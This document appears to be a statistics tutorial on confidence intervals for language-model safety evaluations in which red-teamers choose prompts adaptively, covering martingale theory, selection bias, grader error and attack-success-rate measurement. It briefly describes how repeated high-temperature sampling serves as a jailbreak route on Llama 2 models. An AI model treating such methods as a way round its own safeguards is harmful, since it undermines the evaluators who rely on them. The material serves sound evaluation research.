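# Studentized confidence intervals for safety evaluations with adaptively chosen prompts

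## What is a Studentized interval, and what changes when prompts depend on earlier answers?

In a safety evaluation of a language model, evaluators send the model a series of prompts, grade each response, and report a failure rate, which is the share of prompts on which the response counts as a failure. The rate from a finite test varies from run to run, so careful evaluators attach an error bar, usually a 95% confidence interval. The interval is Studentized if its width comes from a standard error computed from the same data as the estimate. The name comes from "Student", the pseudonym William Gosset used when he introduced the t-statistic in 1908. *Pseudo-maximization and self-normalized processes* (de la Peña, Klass and Lai, 2007) treats the t-statistic as the prototype of a family of statistics that divide a sum by a measure of its own spread.

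Textbook theory assumes that the tester chose the prompts, or drew them at random, without regard to the responses. In much safety testing, the tester instead chooses each new prompt based on earlier prompts and responses, which is called adaptive sampling. For example, a red-teamer, whose job is to provoke failures, gets a harmful answer to one prompt and tries a similar one. Software can do the same. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's alignment testing, describes 2,300 sessions per model in which an investigator model probes the target and can rewind or restart the conversation. Adaptive sampling removes the independence that the textbook relies on to derive its error bar.

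### Independent prompts

Suppose a tester has a bank of 1,000 prompts. The model fails with probability 60% each time it gets a prompt from the weak half of the bank, and 2% each time it gets one from the sturdy half. The average over the bank, called the bank rate, is (60% + 2%)/2 = 31%. The tester can tell which half a prompt belongs to (for example, because the halves cover different topics) but does not know any of these percentages.

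Suppose first that the tester makes 200 queries and draws each prompt at random from the full bank. Write $Y_t = 1$ if round $t$ ends in a failure and $Y_t = 0$ otherwise. The estimate is the sample mean $\bar Y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^n Y_t$. Each $Y_t$ has the same failure probability $\theta = 0.31$ and variance $\theta(1-\theta)$, and because the draws are independent the variances add, so $\bar Y$ has variance $\theta(1-\theta)/n$. The tester does not know $\theta$ and has to estimate that variance from the data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula for the standard error, which works for any kind of score, and its special case for outcomes of 0 or 1:

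$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=1}^n (Y_t-\bar Y)^2}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}_{0/1} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar Y(1-\bar Y)}{n}}.$$

The two differ only by the factor $\sqrt{n/(n-1)}$, about a quarter of a percent at 200 prompts. The 95% interval is $\bar Y \pm 1.96 \times \mathrm{SE}$. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which, by the central limit theorem, approximates the distribution of an average of many independent terms. The 0/1 version is called the Wald interval. If the 200 queries produce 62 failures, the estimate is 31%, the standard error is 3.3 percentage points, and the interval runs from 24.6% to 37.4%.

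The "95%" refers to coverage, the probability that the interval contains its target over repetitions of the whole procedure. Any single interval either contains the target or misses it. Coverage is defined only once the target is specified, and there is more than one possible target. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy over the wider population of similar questions, and adaptive testing adds more possible targets.

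Even with independent prompts, a nominal 95% interval has only approximately 95% coverage. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of evaluations with known true rates and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval did so 92.5% of the time. Coverage gets worse at low failure rates, which is where one hopes a well-defended model sits. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, computed the coverage exactly. For a true rate of 0.5%, it climbs to 94.5% at 591 trials and then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop occurs because the upper end of the interval for a run with exactly one failure is just above 0.5% at 591 trials but just below it at 592, so every such run now misses the true rate. Runs with no failures miss in either case,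 since $\bar Y = 0$ makes the standard error zero and the interval shrinks to a point.

A standard fix is the Wilson interval, which contains every rate $\theta$ satisfying $|\bar Y - \theta| \le 1.96\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/n}$. It uses the variance implied by each candidate rate, so it never has zero width. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper on defending models against multi-turn attacks, reports Wilson intervals for safety rates on suites of 500 to 1,400 held-out dialogues. The Wilson interval improves on Wald's for small samples and rates near zero, but it assumes the same binomial model, with independent trials and one common probability.

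Evaluators already have a method for handling a mild form of dependence. When several questions share a reading passage, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within each group of questions. On the reading-comprehension benchmark DROP, clustering tripled the standard error. But the method assumes that the groups are independent draws, and an adaptive run may have no independent groups because each prompt may depend on everything before it.

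### Prompts that depend on the history

In an adaptive evaluation, the tester chooses prompt $X_t$ based on the history, which is everything recorded before round $t$. Probability theorists call the growing sequence of these histories a filtration. If the choice involves a random draw, the history for round $t$ also includes the drawn prompt, because the tester knows it before the model answers.

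The conditional failure probability $p_t$ is the probability, given the history, that round $t$ ends in a failure. In the bank above it is 0.60 when the tester asks a weak prompt and 0.02 when the tester asks a sturdy one. Subtract it from the outcome and what remains is the surprise of the round,

$$d_t = Y_t - p_t.$$

Given the history, $d_t$ has expected value zero. A term with this property is called a martingale difference. The property holds however the tester chooses prompts, because $p_t$ is by definition the average outcome at that point.

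The path rate $\bar p_n$ is the average failure probability of the prompts asked in this run. The error in estimating it with $\bar Y$ is $\bar Y - \bar p_n = S_n/n$, where $S_n = \sum_{t=1}^n d_t$ is the sum of the surprises.

To put an error bar on $S_n$ one needs its variance, and here the martingale property does most of the work that independence did before. Take two rounds $s < t$. By the time the tester asks prompt $t$, the value of $d_s$ is already on record, so the expected product $d_s d_t$ given the history is $d_s$ times zero. All the cross terms in $S_n^2$ therefore vanish on average, and only the squares remain. There are two natural ways to add up the squares:

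$$Q_n = \sum_{t=1}^n d_t^2, \qquad V_n^2 = \sum_{t=1}^n \mathbb{E}\left[d_t^2 \mid \text{history}\right] = \sum_{t=1}^n p_t(1-p_t).$$

$Q_n$ is the realized quadratic variation, the sum of the squared surprises that occurred. $V_n^2$ is the predictable quadratic variation, the sum of the variances that someone who knew every $p_t$ could have computed just before each response. Both have expected value equal to the variance of $S_n$. Dividing $S_n$ by $\sqrt{Q_n}$ gives a self-normalized sum.

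Names and notation vary between papers. In *New insights on concentration inequalities for self-normalized martingales*, Bercu and Touati (2018) call $Q_n$ the "total" quadratic variation. In *Berry-Esseen bounds for self-normalized martingales*, Fan and Shao (2017) use $V_n^2$ for a realized sum of squares, the opposite of the usage here.

An interval that uses 1.96 needs an approximately normal distribution as well as the right variance. The surprises are uncorrelated but not independent, because the size of the next one depends on which prompt the tester picks, and that choice depends on earlier responses. Normality is therefore not guaranteed. Bibaut and Kallus (2024) explain in *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments* that in some designs the adaptivity "washes away" as the run gets longer, and the usual normal approximation holds. In others, the sum of the conditional variances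 stays unpredictable, and the approximation can fail.

### A run of five rounds

Suppose the tester starts in the sturdy half, stays in the same half after a failure, and switches halves after a pass. One possible run goes like this.

| Round | Half | $p_t$ | $Y_t$ | $d_t$ | $d_t^2$ | $p_t(1-p_t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sturdy | 0.02 | 0 | −0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.0196 |
| 2 | weak | 0.60 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.1600 | 0.2400 |
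| 3 | weak | 0.60 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.1600 | 0.2400 |
| 4 | weak | 0.60 | 0 | −0.60 | 0.3600 | 0.2400 |
| 5 | sturdy | 0.02 | 0 | −0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.0196 |
| Sum | | 1.84 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.6808 | 0.7592 |

The observed failure rate is 2/5 = 40% and the path rate is 1.84/5 = 36.8%. The gap of 3.2 percentage points equals $S_5/5 = 0.16/5$. The realized quadratic variation is $Q_5 = 0.6808$ and the predictable one is $V_5^2 = 0.7592$. The self-normalized sum is $0.16/\sqrt{0.6808} \approx 0.19$, which would be a very ordinary value for a standard normal variable.

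For 0/1 outcomes, the two variations differ in round $t$ by $d_t^2 - p_t(1-p_t) = (1-2p_t)\,d_t$. The history fixes the factor $1-2p_t$, and the surprise $d_t$ averages zero given the history, so their product does too. In the table, the weak rounds contribute $-0.2 \times 0.20 = -0.04$ and the sturdy rounds contribute $0.96 \times (-0.04) = -0.0384$, for a total difference of $-0.0784$. Over many rounds these terms largely cancel, and if $V_n^2$ grows in proportion to $n$, the ratio $Q_n/V_n^2$ approaches one.

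All of this arithmetic needed the column of $p_t$. A real tester does not have it, and so can compute neither $Q_5$ nor $V_5^2$.

### The practical interval is the binomial interval

What a tester can compute is the sum of squares around the sample mean. Since $Y_t$ is 0 or 1, $Y_t^2 = Y_t$, and so

$$\sum_{t=1}^n (Y_t-\bar Y)^2 = \sum_{t=1}^n Y_t - 2\bar Y\sum_{t=1}^n Y_t + n\bar Y^2 = n\bar Y - n\bar Y^2 = n\bar Y(1-\bar Y).$$

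In the five-round run, the two failures each contribute $0.6^2$ and the three passes each contribute $0.4^2$. The total is 1.2, which equals $5 \times 0.4 \times 0.6$. This identity holds for any list of zeros and ones. It doesn't involve probability, so it doesn't depend on who chose the prompts or why.

If we estimate the variance from the squared deviations in the data, the Studentized interval for an unweighted failure rate from an adaptive run is therefore the ordinary Wald interval, up to a factor of $\sqrt{n/(n-1)}$. We can use the martingale theory to work out when to trust that interval and for what target, but not to get a different one.

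Nor is the sum around the mean quite the same thing as $Q_n$. In the example it is 1.2 against 0.6808. The reason is that $Q_n$ measures each outcome against its own $p_t$, while the practical formula measures all of them against one common average, so differences in difficulty between prompts get counted as noise. In a long run, approximately,

$$n\bar Y(1-\bar Y) \approx Q_n + \sum_{t=1}^n (p_t - \bar p_n)^2,$$

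with an error that is small compared with $n$. If all the $p_t$ are equal the last term disappears. That is the classical case, in which the algebra that de la Peña and colleagues give for the t-statistic applies: the sum of squares around the sample mean is then exactly $Q_n - S_n^2/n$, and the correction $S_n^2/n$ is usually negligible. When the prompts vary in difficulty, the practical standard error is larger than the one built from $Q_n$, so as a measure of the error around the path rate it tends to err on the wide side.

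### Exchangeability and logged propensities

Outcomes are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. With random draws from the whole bank, "failure, then pass" and "pass, then failure" both have probability 0.31 × 0.69, or about 21%. Under the stay-or-switch rule, starting in the sturdy half, "failure, then pass" has probability 0.02 × 0.98, or about 2%, while "pass, then failure" has probability 0.98 × 0.60, or about 59%. The Wald formula uses only the number of failures and the number of rounds. This loses no useful information when outcomes are exchangeable, because every ordering of a given number of failures is equally likely. In an adaptive run, however, the order can carry a good deal of information about which prompts the tester was asking.

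A logged propensity is the recorded probability of selecting a prompt in its round. Suppose that in round 80 the testing software picks the weak half of the bank with probability 0.8, then draws one of that half's 500 prompts at random. The log should show 0.8/500 = 0.0016 for a weak prompt, compared with 0.001 for a uniform draw from all 1,000 prompts. A red-teamer who simply thinks of the next prompt to try doesn't produce a probability to log.

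*Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (Saco, February 2026) proposed Studentizing by realized quadratic variation in adaptive experiments that log these probabilities, where the weighting gives every scored term the same conditional mean. The question here is how much of this approach still holds in a safety evaluation without those conditions.

The tester again makes 200 queries from the bank of 1,000 prompts, but now starts by sampling both halves about equally, notices that most failures come from the weak half, and shifts towards it. Suppose the run ends with 150 weak prompts and 50 sturdy ones, which produce exactly their expected numbers of failures, 90 and 1. The observed failure rate is 91/200 = 45.5%. The Wald standard error is 3.5 points (it would be 3.0 if every $p_t$ were known, using $Q_{200} = 36.98$), and the 95% interval runs from 38.6% to 52.4%.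 The failure rate for the whole bank is still 31%, about four standard errors below the estimate.

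## Which failure rate can the interval be about?

The interval from the 200-query run is calculated correctly, but it misses the bank rate because it is centred on the failure rate of the prompts the tester asked. Three quarters of those prompts came from the weak half of the bank. Whether this is a problem depends on which failure rate the evaluator wants to know.

### Three targets

The path rate is the failure rate to expect if the tester sends the same 200 prompts again, each in a fresh conversation. It is useful for decisions about those particular prompts. For example, developers who patch the model and re-send the list need to know how often the old model tends to fail on it and how much of the first count was luck. The responses are random, and so is the target, the path rate itself, because a tester who chose prompts adaptively again would end up with different ones.

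Statisticians have previously used targets that change from run to run. *Robust Estimation of Data-Dependent Causal Effects based on Observing a Single Time-Series* (2018) proposed one that averages, over the time points of a single series, a quantity defined given the observed history. Bibaut and Kallus mention another, the value of whichever option looked best at the end of an experiment that kept shifting trials towards the better-looking options. For such a target, 95% coverage means that in 95% of runs the interval contains that run's own path rate. Bibaut and Kallus distinguish this marginal guarantee from a conditional one, which would also have to hold within a subset of runs, such as those that ended up with 80% weak prompts.

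The bank rate, over either a fixed list or a distribution of prompts, is the number to use for comparing two models, tracking one model across versions, or checking a model against a release threshold, because the prompts stay the same while the models change. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, construct intervals for the equivalent quantity on capability benchmarks. They treat the model's result on each question as fixed, so the only randomness is in which questions the evaluator samples. In the two-half bank the responses are also random, but the target is a constant in both cases.

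The procedure rate is the probability that a fresh run of the same testing procedure succeeds within its budget. It is useful for decisions about attackers because it is the chance that someone with this method and this many queries would succeed against the model. Everything about the run is random, including the prompts, the responses and the point at which the attacker stops.

The three rates can differ widely. In the five-round example with the stay-or-switch rule, the bank rate is 31%, and the path rate in the run shown earlier was 36.8%. If a run counts as a success when it produces at least one failure, the procedure rate is about 85%. This is because a run without any failures alternates between the halves, which has probability 0.98 × 0.40 × 0.98 × 0.40 × 0.98, or about 15%. Each run provides only one observation of the procedure rate, however many queries it contains, so estimating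 that rate takes repeated runs.

### What an attack success rate estimates

Red-teamers usually report an "attack success rate", which can refer to more than one of these targets. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that every attack success rate estimates some underlying probability, and that comparing two rates makes sense only if their underlying probabilities are comparable. Otherwise, the comparison is like comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

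The main example in Chouldechova and colleagues is a paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported attack success rates on Llama 2 13B Chat of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for a rival method, GCG. GCG takes 500 steps to optimize a string of characters that the attacker appends to a harmful request. Huang and colleagues sampled one response to the request with the final string and graded it. For their own method, they sampled 8 responses under each of 49 settings of the model's sampling parameters, 392 in all, and graded only the one that a scoring model picked as most promising. The result is roughly the rate at which at least one of the 392 responses succeeds, which Chouldechova and colleagues call a top-1 rate. If each response to a request independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of getting at least one harmful response is $1-0.99^{392}\approx 98\%$.

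Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two Llama 2 chat models with 100 requests, drawing 49 responses to each request under each setting. The one-shot rate, which counts single responses, stayed around 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the sampling is). The top-1 rate climbed steeply with temperature. At higher temperatures many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, but more of them moved from practically no chance to a small one, which is enough when the attacker gets 49 tries. For example, if a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, both rates are 20%. If every request instead succeeds 20% of the time, the one-shot rate is still 20%, but the top-1 rate over 49 tries is $1-0.8^{49}$, which is over 99.99%.

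They also tried plain repetition as an attack, sampling 50 responses per request at a high temperature with no jailbreak. The top-1 rate on Llama 2 7B Chat was 0.83. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study by Chu and colleagues had scored 0.88 on Llama 2, though with a different grader. These models are old and we can infer little about current ones from the percentages, but the arithmetic applies to any model whose responses vary.

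In this report's terms, a one-shot rate over a fixed list of requests is a bank rate. A top-1 rate is a procedure rate for the procedure "ask up to $K$ times", averaged over the list. The raw failure rate from an adaptive run is usually neither a bank rate nor a procedure rate. Suppose a red-teamer pursues each harmful goal until an attempt succeeds, and each attempt has a 5% chance of success. Each goal then takes 20 attempts on average, so the failure rate is about 5% per query and 100% per goal.

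Even a properly estimated bank rate reflects any faults in the bank's prompts. Chu and colleagues published 160 "harmful" prompts, ten of them about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked those ten against the usage policy they were meant to violate, and found that complying would clearly violate it in only one case.

### Noise and selection

Write $\theta$ for the bank rate. The error of the observed failure rate, as an estimate of $\theta$, splits into two parts:

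$$\bar Y - \theta \;=\; \frac{S_n}{n} \;+\; (\bar p_n - \theta).$$

This follows from adding and subtracting the path rate $\bar p_n$, since $\bar Y - \bar p_n = S_n/n$. The first term is noise, the average of the surprises. The second term is selection, the difference between the prompts the tester asked and the prompts in the bank.

The noise shrinks as the number of queries $n$ grows. Its variance is the expected value of $V_n^2$ divided by $n^2$. Each round adds $p_t(1-p_t)$, which is at most 1/4, to $V_n^2$, so the standard deviation of the noise is at most $1/(2\sqrt n)$. That is 3.5 percentage points at 200 queries and 1.1 at 2,000. The bound holds for any model and any tester, including one who is trying to mislead.

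It holds because the martingale property is true by construction. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, compare two forecasters of, say, baseball games, and imagine a player called Reality who sets the probability of each outcome. Reality may use any strategy, even acting against the forecasters after seeing their forecasts. The observed average difference in scores, minus the running average of its conditional expectations, is still an average of martingale differences. In an adaptive evaluation, the tester and the model jointly play the part of Reality. Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021) state in *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference* that when the conditional means vary, their intervals cover the "average conditional mean thus far", which is a fixed number only if the means are constant.

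The errors of an adaptive evaluation around the path rate always form a martingale, so this property gives no assurance about the bank rate. The $p_t$ may not correspond to the number the evaluator wants.

In the example, if the tester sends a share $w$ of the queries to the weak half, the path rate is $0.02 + 0.58w$ and the selection term is $0.58(w - 0.5)$. When $w$ is 80%, the path rate is 48.4% and the selection term is 17.4 points. If the observed rate equals its expected value, the 95% interval at 200 queries is 48.4% ± 6.9 points, which excludes 31%.

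The interval misses the bank rate more often as the number of queries grows. With 20 queries, 16 of them weak, the interval is wide enough to contain the bank rate in about 65% of runs. With 200 queries in the same proportions, it contains the bank rate in fewer than one run in a thousand. At 2,000 queries, the half-width is about 2.2 percentage points and the bank rate is more than 15 standard errors away. If the tester gets better at finding weak prompts during the run, $w$ also rises, so the selection term may grow.

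Survey statisticians know this problem well. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an identity for the difference between a sample average and a population average, however the sample came about. Applied to the failure probabilities of a bank from which the tester asks a fraction $f$ of the prompts, each at most once, it reads

$$\bar p_n - \theta = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma,$$

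where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the failure probabilities in the bank and $\rho$ is the correlation, across the bank, between a prompt's failure probability and whether the tester asked it. In the example $\sigma$ is 0.29. Asking 200 different prompts out of 1,000 gives $f = 0.2$, so the square root is 2. With 160 weak prompts among the 200, $\rho$ is 0.3, and 0.3 × 2 × 0.29 gives the 17.4 points again.

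Meng estimated a correlation of only about −0.005 between responding to a large 2016 election survey and supporting Donald Trump. At that level, answers from 2.3 million people would be about as accurate as a simple random sample of 400. Meng warns that "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". Red-teamers deliberately select prompts that are likely to cause failures, while pollsters try to avoid selection related to the outcome, so we should expect a much larger correlation in red-teaming.

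*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* shows the same pattern by comparing two 2021 surveys of vaccination in India with official figures. The larger survey had a median of 25,000 respondents and an average error of 37%, while the smaller one had 2,700 respondents and an average error of 14%.

We can't estimate $\rho$ from the sample alone, because it contains only prompts that the tester asked. In the toy bank, we could average each half separately and give the two averages equal weight, since the halves are labelled and the prompts within each half are alike. Real banks are rarely divided into labelled groups of similar prompts.

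Machine-learning researchers meet the same bias in active learning, in which a program chooses the data points for people to label next. In *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) proved that the expected value of the plain average over such points is the average of their expected losses, which in general differs from the population average. They found that the bias can help when training a neural network, but it has no such benefit for measuring a failure rate. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) isolates the cause by comparing two estimates under the same rule for choosing test points. Over 1,000 simulated trials, the plain average was biased, while an estimate that weighted the points to correct for their selection had a bias of about zero.

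### The arrival condition

Saco's theorem about adaptive experiments has no selection term, because of an assumption about who enters the experiment. Units, such as patients or users of a website, arrive one at a time. The platform gives each unit one of two treatments, with a logged probability that may depend on all earlier results. The arrival condition is that this policy may affect which treatment a unit gets but not which units arrive. Saco states it as independent draws from one population, then points out that the proof needs less:

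$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tau(X_t) \mid \text{history before unit } t \text{ arrives}\right] = \theta_0 \quad \text{in every round.}$$

Here $\tau(x)$ is the average effect of the treatment on units with characteristics $x$, and $\theta_0$ is its average over the population. Weighting by the logged probabilities gives each unit a score whose expected value is $\tau(X_t)$. The last step uses the arrival condition, which makes the average of $\tau(X_t)$ equal to $\theta_0$ in each round. All the scores therefore have the same mean given the past, and their errors around $\theta_0$ form a martingale.

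In some safety tests, the developer adapts the treatment each request receives but not which requests arrive. For example, a developer might route each request that real users send to a deployed model to one of two safety filters, gradually favouring the filter that seems to work better. This example assumes that the filters don't affect which users come back.

In a red-team run the prompts are the units, and the tester picks them. The matching requirement would be that, whatever has happened so far, the next prompt has a 31% chance of producing a failure, judged before the tester picks it. If the tester will choose the weak half with probability 0.8, that chance is 48.4%. The draws are no longer independent, and their conditional mean is no longer constant. A tester could adapt and keep the mean constant, for instance by switching between topics of equal difficulty, but a tester looking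 for failures is trying to raise it. Exchangeability generally fails too, as it did under the stay-or-switch rule.

Uniform random draws meet the weaker condition. The selection term can still be nonzero in a single run, as when a tester happens to draw 105 weak prompts out of 200 and gets a path rate 1.45 points above the bank rate. But these deviations have mean zero given the past, so they form a second martingale average, which shrinks like the first. In the variance per query, the noise contributes the average of $p(1-p)$ over the bank, which is 0.1298, and the drawing of prompts contributes $0.29^2 = 0.0841$. The sum is 0.2139, which equals the $0.31 \times 0.69$ that the Wald formula estimates.

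The surplus width that the previous section found in the practical interval comes from the spread of difficulty between prompts. This spread is irrelevant to the path rate, but it is a real source of error when estimating the bank rate from random draws, so the extra width is needed there. When a tester picks the prompts, the same formula still adds this width, but it allows only for random variation in the draw. The systematic shift towards weak prompts can be many times larger than that variation.

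One can also relabel the experiment so that the prompt is the treatment and each fresh conversation is the unit, which makes the arrival condition look plausible again. But reweighting by logged propensities then requires the tester to have given every prompt in the bank a known, nonzero probability of being chosen.

### Deterministic models

Suppose the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. In the weak half, 300 of the 500 prompts always fail and the other 200 never do. In the sturdy half, 10 always fail and 490 never do. The bank rate is still 31%, but once the tester has chosen a prompt, $p_t$ is either 0 or 1 and equals $Y_t$, so every surprise $d_t$ is zero. If the tester observes a failure rate of 45.5%, the path rate is exactly 45.5%, and an error bar for it should have no width.

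The self-normalized sum $S_n/\sqrt{Q_n}$ is then zero divided by zero. The martingale property holds trivially (Choe and Ramdas explicitly allow Reality to fix an outcome in advance), but there is no random variation for the normal distribution to approximate. Waudby-Smith and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the sum of the conditional variances grows without limit.

The Wald formula still gives ±6.9 points, but all of that width now comes from differences between prompts. This is a sensible error bar for the bank rate if the prompts are drawn uniformly at random, but it fits neither rate if they are hand-picked, because the path rate has no error and the formula ignores the main error in the bank rate.

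Few deployed models are perfectly deterministic. Wu and colleagues cite Blackwell and colleagues, who found that evaluation results varied from run to run even at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. But a model can still be close to deterministic on most prompts, and then $Q_n$ is small and the practical interval is much too wide for the path rate.

### Carry-over within a conversation

So far we have assumed that each prompt has one failure probability. In a conversation with many turns, that probability depends on the earlier turns. For example, a model that has complied with a mild request may be more likely to comply with a worse one.

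Suppose the five-round run now takes place in a single conversation, and a weak prompt fails 60% of the time in a fresh conversation but 80% of the time right after another failure. Rounds 3 and 4 then have $p_t = 0.80$, which raises the path rate from 36.8% to 44.8%, while the observed rate stays at 40%. The martingale argument still holds because the history includes the conversation. But the path rate now describes the prompts in the order and context in which they occurred, rather than the prompts alone. Re-sending the five prompts in fresh conversations would produce an average failure rate of 36.8%.

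Medical researchers have the same difficulty in trials that give one patient a series of treatments, because an earlier treatment may still be working when the next one starts. *Anytime-valid inference in N-of-1 trials* (2023) defines each effect given the treatments so far. The quantity being estimated therefore depends on the sequence of treatments, but the method needs no model of how their effects carry over. Saco's theorem instead excludes carry-over by assuming that a unit's outcome depends only on its own treatment.

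Carry-over is a serious problem for the bank rate because it leaves a prompt without a single failure probability. A bank of whole tasks or conversations avoids this. Wu and colleagues note that the items in a bank may be interactive tasks, provided that each one ends in a single success or failure. Starting a new conversation for every prompt also works. The tester may remember earlier responses, since this affects only the choice of the next prompt, but the model must not have them in its context.

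### Imperfect graders

$Y_t$ records whether a grader, often another language model, marked the response as a failure. All the intervals here therefore concern graded failures. If the grader catches a fraction TPR of true failures (the true positive rate) and wrongly flags a fraction FPR of harmless responses (the false positive rate), a true failure rate $\alpha$ leads to an expected graded rate of

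$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a grader can make two equally safe models look different. In their example, both models have a true rate of 0.5 and the grader is 80% accurate on each, but the expected graded rates are 0.6 and 0.46. This happens, for instance, if the grader has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 on the first model, and a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the second.

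Graders do seem to differ in this way. Chouldechova and colleagues cite Andriushchenko and colleagues, who scored one attack with two graders. A rule-based grader gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT grader gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order. Andriushchenko and colleagues also found that both of their graders often labelled a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, and that such errors were rare on other models.

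The relative effect is largest when failures are rare. If a model truly fails on 0.5% of prompts and the grader has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, the expected graded rate is 2.4%, and about four in five of the recorded failures are false alarms. A larger sample gives a tighter interval around 2.4%.

Adaptive sampling can add to this, because the tester chooses prompts based on the grader's recorded verdicts. If some type of harmless answer regularly triggers a false alarm, a tester who follows up on recorded failures will ask for more answers of that type. The false positive rate during the run may then be well above the rate measured beforehand on randomly chosen responses, so using the earlier value in the formula would not correct the failure rate. To estimate the true path rate, the evaluator needs people to re-grade a random sample of responses from the run.

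## What do Hall and Heyde's limit theorems guarantee?

An interval for the path rate only has to account for noise, and ±1.96 standard errors gives 95% coverage if the self-normalized sum $S_n/\sqrt{Q_n}$ is close to a standard normal variable. The usual reference for when this happens is *Martingale Limit Theory and Its Application*, a 1980 book by Peter Hall and Chris Heyde. Paul Lévy had proved a central limit theorem for martingales in 1935 under strict assumptions, which Brown and McLeish relaxed in the 1970s. In 1977 Hall allowed the variance to converge to a random variable instead of a number, and *From classical to modern central limit theorems* (2024) points out that the limit may then not be normal.

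### Theorem 3.2

The theorem is about what happens as runs get longer. For a run of $n$ rounds, write $X_{n,t} = d_t/\sqrt n$, so that the terms add up to $S_n/\sqrt n$, which neither shrinks to zero nor blows up. Theorem 3.2 of the book, which *Ancestral Inference and Learning for Branching Processes in Random Environments* (2025) restates in full, has three conditions:

- No single term dominates. The largest $|X_{n,t}|$ in the run converges to zero in probability, and the expected value of its square stays bounded.
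- The sum of squares settles. $\sum_t X_{n,t}^2$ converges in probability to a finite limit $\eta^2$, which may be random.
- The histories are nested. Whatever is on record by round $t$ of a run of length $n$ is also on record by round $t$ of a run of length $n+1$.

Under these conditions $\sum_t X_{n,t}$ converges in distribution to a variable with characteristic function

$$\varphi(u) = \mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(-\tfrac12 \eta^2 u^2\right)\right].$$

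A normal variable with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ has characteristic function $\exp(-\frac12\sigma^2u^2)$. The formula averages these functions over the possible values of $\eta^2$, so the limit is a mixture of normals. It has the same distribution as $\eta Z$, where $Z$ is standard normal and independent of $\eta$. If the variance stabilizes, meaning that $\eta^2$ is the same number in every run, the mixture reduces to a single normal distribution and the nesting condition is unnecessary.

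For an unweighted failure rate, most of the theorem's conditions hold automatically. A surprise is never larger than 1, so no term exceeds $1/\sqrt n$. The histories are nested if the tester follows a rule that ignores the planned length of the run, because a run of 2,000 queries then starts as a run of 200 would. The remaining condition is that the sum of squares, $Q_n/n$, converges. The gap between $Q_n/n$ and $V_n^2/n$ vanishes in long runs, so $Q_n/n$ converges if the average of $p_t(1-p_t)$ does. Hall and Heyde's Corollary 3.1 gives the same conclusion directly from the predictable variation, with a slightly different condition on large terms. In the two-half bank, where a weak prompt contributes 0.24 and a sturdy one 0.0196, the average converges if the share of weak prompts does. That share may converge to different values in different runs.

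Suppose the tester opens with one weak prompt, then spends the rest of the run in the weak half if the model fails and in the sturdy half if it passes. Then $\eta^2$ is 0.24 with probability 0.6 and 0.0196 with probability 0.4. The error in the path rate has a standard deviation of about $0.49/\sqrt n$ in runs that stay in the weak half and $0.14/\sqrt n$ in runs that move to the sturdy half.

An evaluator who overlooked this might use one variance for every run, such as the average over both kinds, $0.6\times0.24 + 0.4\times0.0196 = 0.152$. When runs are long, the nominal 95% interval would then cover the path rate 88% of the time for weak runs and almost always for sturdy ones. Overall coverage would be about 93%, with all of the shortfall coming from the weak runs.

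The same kind of limit occurs outside testing. *On convergence to non normal laws for ergodic random fields* (2026) derives the formula for stationary sequences of martingale differences, where $\eta^2$ is the long-run average of their squares. That average is constant if the sequence is ergodic, which means roughly that every long run has the same proportion of each outcome. Runs are not ergodic in this sense when a tester commits to one half of a prompt bank after the first response, because runs on different halves never come to resemble each other.

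### Dividing by a random variance

The repair is to divide $S_n$ by each run's own standard error, $\sqrt{Q_n}$. In the limit, $S_n/\sqrt n$ behaves like $\eta Z$ and $\sqrt{Q_n/n}$ approaches $\eta$, so their ratio should behave like $Z$. This conclusion is correct, but it doesn't follow from Slutsky's theorem, the usual justification, because that theorem requires the denominator to converge to a constant and $\eta$ can vary between runs.

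Convergence in distribution describes only the histogram of errors over all runs. The histogram would look the same if the largest errors all occurred in runs with a small $\eta$, and dividing by $\eta$ would then make those errors even larger relative to the rest. To justify dividing by $\eta$, we need to know the joint distribution of the errors and the variances.

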